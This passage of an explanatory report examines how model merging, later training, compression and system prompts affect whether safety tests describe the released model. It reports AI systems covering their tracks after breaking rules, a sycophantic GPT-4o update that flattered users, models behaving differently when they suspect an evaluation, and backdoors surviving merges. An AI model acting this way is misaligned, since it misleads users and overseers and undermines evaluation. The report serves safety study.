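Part of the collapse may be a loss of the answer format rather than of recognition. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25% if the levels were equally common, so scores near zero suggest that many answers contained no valid rating. The starting model had the same problem. The linear merge also refused 81% of attacks while answering 81% of harmless prompts, so it could still distinguish many of them. Losing the format would still break a product that relied on the ratings.

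### AlignMerge and its baselines

Roy and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by building safety into the merge. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\|\delta-\Delta_k\|_G^2+\lambda_A\|P_A\delta\|_{F_A}^2+\lambda_B\big[\max(0,\;A_{\min}-A(\delta))\big]^2.$$

The first term keeps the merge close to the input models, whose changes are Δₖ. The second penalises movement in the directions where small changes most affect safety behaviour. The third applies when a safety score A falls below a chosen minimum. G and F_A measure how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in each direction.

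The second term shrinks changes but doesn't remove them. For example, in a direction where G is 1 and the penalty strength is 3, the best δ is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the average change.

Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a safety-trained version and two specialist models. They compared the AlignMerge method with six others, including Fisher-weighted averaging, which gives each model more influence over the weights that most affect its outputs.

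| Model | Toxic answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4% |
| Safety model | 6.1% |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8% |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1% |
| Plain average | 22.7% |
| Task vectors | 21.9% |
| Fisher-weighted average | 19.2% |
| TIES | 17.6% |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% |

AlignMerge had the lowest rate of any merge and scored 82.0 at following instructions, the same as the plain average. The ranking was the same when results were averaged over four other model families. However, the results don't show safe models becoming unsafe when merged. Both specialists were already more toxic than the model they started from, and every merge was less toxic than either specialist. Every merge would therefore have met any toxicity limit that all four inputs met.

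The plain average looks slightly worse than the mean of the four inputs' rates, 18.6%, might lead us to expect. Without the safety model, the mean is 22.8%, almost exactly the plain average's rate. This could be a coincidence, or the baseline may have given the safety model little or no weight. In that case, some of AlignMerge's advantage would come from including the safety model. AlignMerge also gives larger shares to inputs with better safety scores.

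The source of the rest of the gain is unclear. The second term discourages any movement in the safety-sensitive directions, including towards safer behaviour, and the third favours only a score close to the starting model's. Neither term rewards making the merged model much safer than the starting model, yet removing the second raised the toxicity rate to 14.7%, and removing the third raised it to 13.9%.

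Two of the baselines were designed to protect safety. *SafeMERGE* merges a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one only in the layers where the fine-tuned model appears to depart from safe behaviour. MergeAlign comes from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, by Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues. They found that interpolating between the weight changes from a model's specialist training and those from safety training made the specialist safer while preserving its usefulness. An earlier version, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, reports this result for Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance.

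Roy and colleagues credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as learning coefficients from synthetic safety data, which is closer to Hammoud's method. The MergeAlign result in the table could therefore come from either method.

### Merging compared with mixing the data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere compared merging with joint training as ways to make a model both safe and capable. Using the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, they merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. They compared the results with a model trained on a mixture of both kinds of data. The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

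| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 39.2% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 65.1% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 55.9% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing, with gains of up to 10% in safety and 8% in general performance, but those gains come from different merges. TIES after DPO gave the largest safety gain but did 7.4 points worse than the mixture on general prompts. SLERP was the only method that improved on the mixture on both measures after SFT and after DPO. After SFT, the other three merges were less safe than the mixture.

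Every merge's result fell between those of its two inputs when the researchers averaged over the languages, but results in individual languages were less predictable. In Hindi, three of the four SFT merges reduced harmful answers more than either input did. In Spanish, all four did worse than the mixture. A developer who checked only the average, or tested only in English, would have missed these differences.

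The researchers also trained a separate model for each of six languages, each with some safety data, and merged them. The merged model gave up to 6.6% fewer harmful answers than a single model trained on all the languages together. Including safety data in every model's training may have helped.

### When merging preserves or weakens an unwanted trait

Merging can also reduce unwanted behaviour. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found that merging strengthened knowledge the models shared and usually erased knowledge that only one of them had. They used this to reduce social biases and the memorisation of training data.

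Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested the same idea on models that had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had also become misaligned on unrelated questions. They merged adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B rather than whole models. When both inputs were broadly misaligned, the merge's misalignment rate was 83 to 96% of the rate predicted by linear interpolation between the inputs. When one input was misaligned and the other was harmless, an equal-weight merge kept about 1% of the original misalignment.

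An audit of one input model can reliably predict the merged model's behaviour only if the other input models share the behaviour it measured. If merging can remove one model's misalignment, it can also remove safe behaviour, such as refusals, that only one model learned.

But sharing isn't the only thing that matters. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, refusal survived at half strength even though only one of the inputs refused attacks reliably. The size of the changes may explain the difference. Zhou and Rodolà scaled their adapters to equal size in most experiments. Without this scaling, a strongly aligned partner eliminated the misalignment even when it made up only 10% of the merge.

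The broad misalignment also faded before the narrow harm did. When a harmless adapter made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its general misalignment but 37% of its harmful medical advice. A developer who tested the merged model only with general questions could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

A related risk arises when developers average a fine-tuned model with an earlier one to recover a lost skill, as Cohere and Hugging Face did for long documents. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model.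 The results are consistent with that claim, but averaging does not guarantee it.

### Traits that appear only in some situations

Some unwanted behaviour appears only in particular situations, and a test that omits those situations will miss it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed averaging a suspect model with several others, on the theory that this would weaken a trait found in only one of them. *BadJudge* (2025) likewise describes such traits as diluted when the affected model makes up about half of the merged model.

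Later evidence shows that a trait can survive merging even when the affected model has only half the weight. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), the trait appeared in 92% of trials when the affected model was one of two in an equal merge, and in 88% when it was one of three. The rate dropped to 17% with four models, 4% with five, and zero with six or seven.

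Those rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per merge. Zero cases in 24 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, so the larger merges may have kept some of the trait. None of the merges showed the trait outside the situation that triggered it, so all of them would have passed an ordinary safety test.

### Do these results carry over to production models?

In most of these experiments, the merged model did not do clearly worse than its worst input on the same test. The main exception was Li and colleagues' deliberately constructed models. If a developer has run the same demanding tests on every input, the worst result is a reasonable first guess at how badly the merged model could do. The merged model could still do worse, and the guess is of little use if nobody tested the maths or code expert for refusals.

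Averages of neighbouring checkpoints carry the least risk. The six checkpoints averaged to make the base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* were 25 training steps apart. Averaging models that close together is unlikely to raise the loss much, so the failures of the merged specialists above are weak evidence about merges like this one.

Expert merges such as Command A's have more in common with the experiments. In both cases, the merged models came from a common starting model, yet some of the experimental merges still lost safety skills. However, Cohere's instruction training before the split and the shared data afterwards may have made safe behaviour common to all six experts. If so, Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that much of it would survive merging. Anything that only the safety expert had learned would be more likely to be lost.

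It is harder to judge whether these results hold at larger scale, because the largest model in the safety experiments had about 14 billion parameters, compared with Command A's 111 billion. Cohere found merging very stable at Command A's size, but based that finding mostly on capability scores. Most of the safety experiments also merged only two models, while production merges often combine more.

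Training after the merge can repair some of the damage. When Aakanksha and colleagues applied DPO after merging their SFT models, the reduction in harmful answers rose from 58.2% to 61.2%. Applying DPO to the separate models before merging gave a smaller reduction, 57.8%, but a higher win rate on general prompts, 78% against 74%. T-Tech found that later training can also undo what a merge preserved. Both effects make the separate models' test results weaker evidence about the released model.

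## Which version of a model do developers say they tested?

A safety result applies to the version of the model tested, under the settings of the test. Before release, a developer can still merge the weights again, train them further, compress them, rewrite the system prompt or change the filters around the model. Meta's report on Llama 3 doesn't make clear whether most of its safety tests came before or after such changes. More recent statements from Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish between versions more often, and some show that testers had a different version from the one users got.

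### What can change between a test and a release

A later merge, as with SmolLM3, or further training, as with Command A, changes the weights, so any earlier test was run on a different model.

Compression also changes the weights by rounding them. Cohere lists the hardware for Command A+ "at W4A4", meaning each weight and each activation (an intermediate result of the computation) takes up 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If those values were 0.1 apart, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 would both become 0.2. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the model's 218 billion weights from 436 gigabytes to about 109 gigabytes, which fits on the two H100 chips Cohere lists. The rounding is usually harmless, but it can cause faults that benchmarks miss, as in Meta's early 8-bit version of Llama 3. Cohere's documentation page for Command A+ contains no test results, so it doesn't show whether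 Cohere tested the 4-bit version, an uncompressed one or both.

A new system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol more often failed to mention obstacles to their work than the previous model did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A rate measured without those instructions would therefore be too high for Codex, but it could still be accurate for customers who use the same weights through OpenAI's API.

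### Anthropic's statements about Claude

Developers usually publish a system card at launch that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, so tests of the 5.2 weights don't cover those answers.

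For its June 2026 pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, and expected Fable 5's alignment to be similar because both products use the same underlying model. This is much safer than applying an expert model's results to a merged model, because the two products have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also calls them "two configurations" of one model.

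Results about dangerous capabilities need more care because safeguards affect them directly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that come with its released models. These evaluations measure what the weights can do, which is useful to know in case the safeguards fail, but a user of Fable would get less help than the scores suggest.

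Outside testers may not have the final weights. The independent evaluator METR, the consultancy Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all tested the 5.2 model before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a statement that METR tested an early version, which "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model".

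This mismatch has little effect on METR's main conclusion. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, and if a stronger version probably can't do that, a weaker one probably can't either. The same reasoning doesn't work for behaviour, because an early version could refuse more or fewer harmful requests than the released one, and its research ability doesn't indicate which. Someone evidently compared the two versions on AI research, but the quoted statement doesn't show that METR repeated its tests on the final one.

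A model's name may not identify the version tested either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) describes cases from the model's system card in which it broke rules and covered its tracks, but adds that these seem to have occurred only in earlier versions. Attributing them to the final model would make it seem worse than the evidence showed. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that this checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Accurate reports on "Mythos Preview" could therefore differ on whether it can complete that attack, depending on which checkpoint was tested.

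Safeguards can also have more than one version. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic noted in the change log that the original text had described an initial version of one set of safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Each model therefore had at least two versions, and a jailbreak score from before the adjustment wouldn't describe the adjusted model.

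Mowshowitz writes that the change partly made up for the loss, which implies that OpenAI measured jailbreak resistance again. The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether OpenAI adjusted the weights, the instructions or a filter, or which other tests OpenAI repeated. Over-refusal would be an obvious thing to retest.

Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment tests its staff had built after training. The company added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

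Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) covers a model from the generation before Gemini 4, so its results don't carry over to the current generation. Google DeepMind says in the card that it may update its cards with new evaluations as it improves or revises a model, so a citation needs to include the card's date as well as the model's name.

An earlier Google card, from 2025, covered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and renamed one of them. The version Google had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" became "Experimental (03-25)", and the newer version was called "Preview (05-06)". Someone who had recorded a score for the "Preview" before the change could easily have attached it to the wrong model afterwards. Fortune reported a related worry that year about Google's specialised models, such as those for coding or cybersecurity. An expert warned that fine-tuned versions can behave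 very differently from the model they came from.

All of these statements distinguish versions by date, strength, safeguards or name. None mentions averaging or merging, but that omission doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google combines weights in this way.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Even a developer that tests the right version can miss a serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in unusual detail how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

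For such an update, OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. This time the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

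Part of the explanation is that OpenAI added a reward signal to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the scores by 0.8 points towards the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 1.2 points after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.4 and training pushes the model towards flattery. The real changes were not all reward signals, so their effects would not add up this neatly.

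OpenAI's account covers combined changes to training and doesn't mention averaging or merging weights. The one change it explains in detail, the new reward signal, affects the model during training. So the episode isn't evidence that merging makes models sycophantic. But developers who merge experts face the same difficulty in predicting how a combination will behave from how its parts behave separately.

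OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways:

- It ran evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.
- It ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.
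- It gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the existing version. They seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy specifically, although the company was researching related problems. Its testers were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were positive, and OpenAI launched it because of the signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The comparison with users was a particularly weak safeguard against sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI had also used ratings of that kind in training, so the test partly favoured the behaviour it needed to detect.

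Any description of a tested version should include the system prompt, as OpenAI's repair shows. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In between, users had the same faulty weights with a different prompt, so a sycophancy test could have given different results on Sunday morning and Monday morning.

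OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* (2026), the model was more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users, and the tests also found problems with deception.

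### When the model suspects a test

Even a test of the right weights, with the right prompt and safeguards, can mislead if the model acts differently because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that AISI tested this version with its safeguards off.

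AISI's test therefore differs from everyday use in two ways. Repeating it on the released model with its safeguards on would remove the first difference but not necessarily the second, because the released model might be just as suspicious.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and neither has to change what the model does. But the figure limits how much a good result can reassure us. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test cases that are representative of real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is very likely below 0.3%. But if it considered that it might be in a test in 96% of those cases, only 40 remain in which it apparently didn't, and finding no misbehaviour in those 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

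Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model, and the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes the results from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with AISI's 96%, which counts cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. As cheema points out, these shares also don't show whether the model behaved better or worse in the affected transcripts, or by how much.

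Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

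The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, perhaps because they treated the warnings themselves as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

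These numbers could complicate comparisons between a merged model and its inputs. If every attempt involved one of these two guesses, a model that guessed correctly 60% of the time would score 45.9%. If a merge or further training lowered that share to 40%, the score would fall to 38.2%, even with the same success rate after each guess. The drop would look like damage from the merge, but it might not appear in real use, where the models seldom mention a test.

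OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help rank models even though it misjudged how often each would fail. OpenAI concludes that a model's awareness that it is being tested can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. It therefore also watches models during training and deployment and uses AI agents to search for failures. Observing a deployed model covers the version that people actually use, but only after they have begun using it.

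A more serious worry is that a model could deliberately mislead its testers. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such a system could appear harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. It wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals, partly so that they can steer the model by directly altering its internal activity. Steering could show how the same weights behave when the model is less suspicious that it is being tested. But steering also adds another difference between the tested system and the released one, so testers would have to check that it affects only the suspicion.

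Monitoring a model in use is the natural backup when tests are unreliable, but it is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### What the EU code asks developers to document

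European rules require some disclosure about how developers build their models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out ways to comply with the EU's AI Act. As Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) explains, developers can choose whether to follow the code, though the act itself is binding. Those who sign the transparency chapter can record the required information in a standard *Model Documentation Form*. Several of its fields bear on merging and versions:

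| Field | What the developer enters | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier and the public versions covered | Authorities and companies building on the model |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a secure hash, where available | Authorities |
| Model dependencies | Models already on the market that this one modifies or fine-tunes | Authorities and companies building on the model |
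| Training process | Main stages, techniques and key design choices, in about 400 words | Authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made the key design choices, in about 200 words | Authorities |

A merge of six experts would fit under the training process, since it is a main stage and a key design choice. Averaging a few neighbouring checkpoints might not seem important enough for a 400-word summary. The form doesn't mention merging by name, and the sample answer covers only pretraining and training on human preferences.

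Even a full answer might not reach the people who could use it. Authorities see the training description only if they request it, and that part of the form isn't meant for companies that build products on the model. Those companies receive other parts of the form, within 14 days according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

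The form has no field for test scores or for the version tested. Developers describe the size and source of their testing data, so a completed form could give the number of test examples without any results. The code also has a safety and security chapter for developers of models that pose systemic risk, so the form covers only part of what they are expected to do.

The authenticity field comes closest to identifying an exact version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. If a developer published the hash of the model used in each safety test, anyone with the downloaded weights could check whether they matched. But the field covers only evidence about the distributed model, and the form doesn't connect that evidence to any test.

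Cohere's documentation page for Command A+ shares many headings with the form, including "Model dependencies", where Cohere entered "N/A". On the form, that field applies only to models made by modifying or fine-tuning models "previously placed on the market". If Cohere uses the heading in the same sense, "N/A" means that Command A+ isn't a modified version of a model already on the market, such as Command A.

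A developer normally doesn't have to list its own experts in the field, because it has never offered them to anyone. If KBTG Labs put its merged finance model on the EU market, for example, it would presumably have to list Qwen3-8B, a public model that went into the merge. Cohere would not have had to list the six private experts merged into Command A. The "N/A" for Command A+ is therefore equally compatible with a model trained in a single line and with one merged from experts that Cohere never released.
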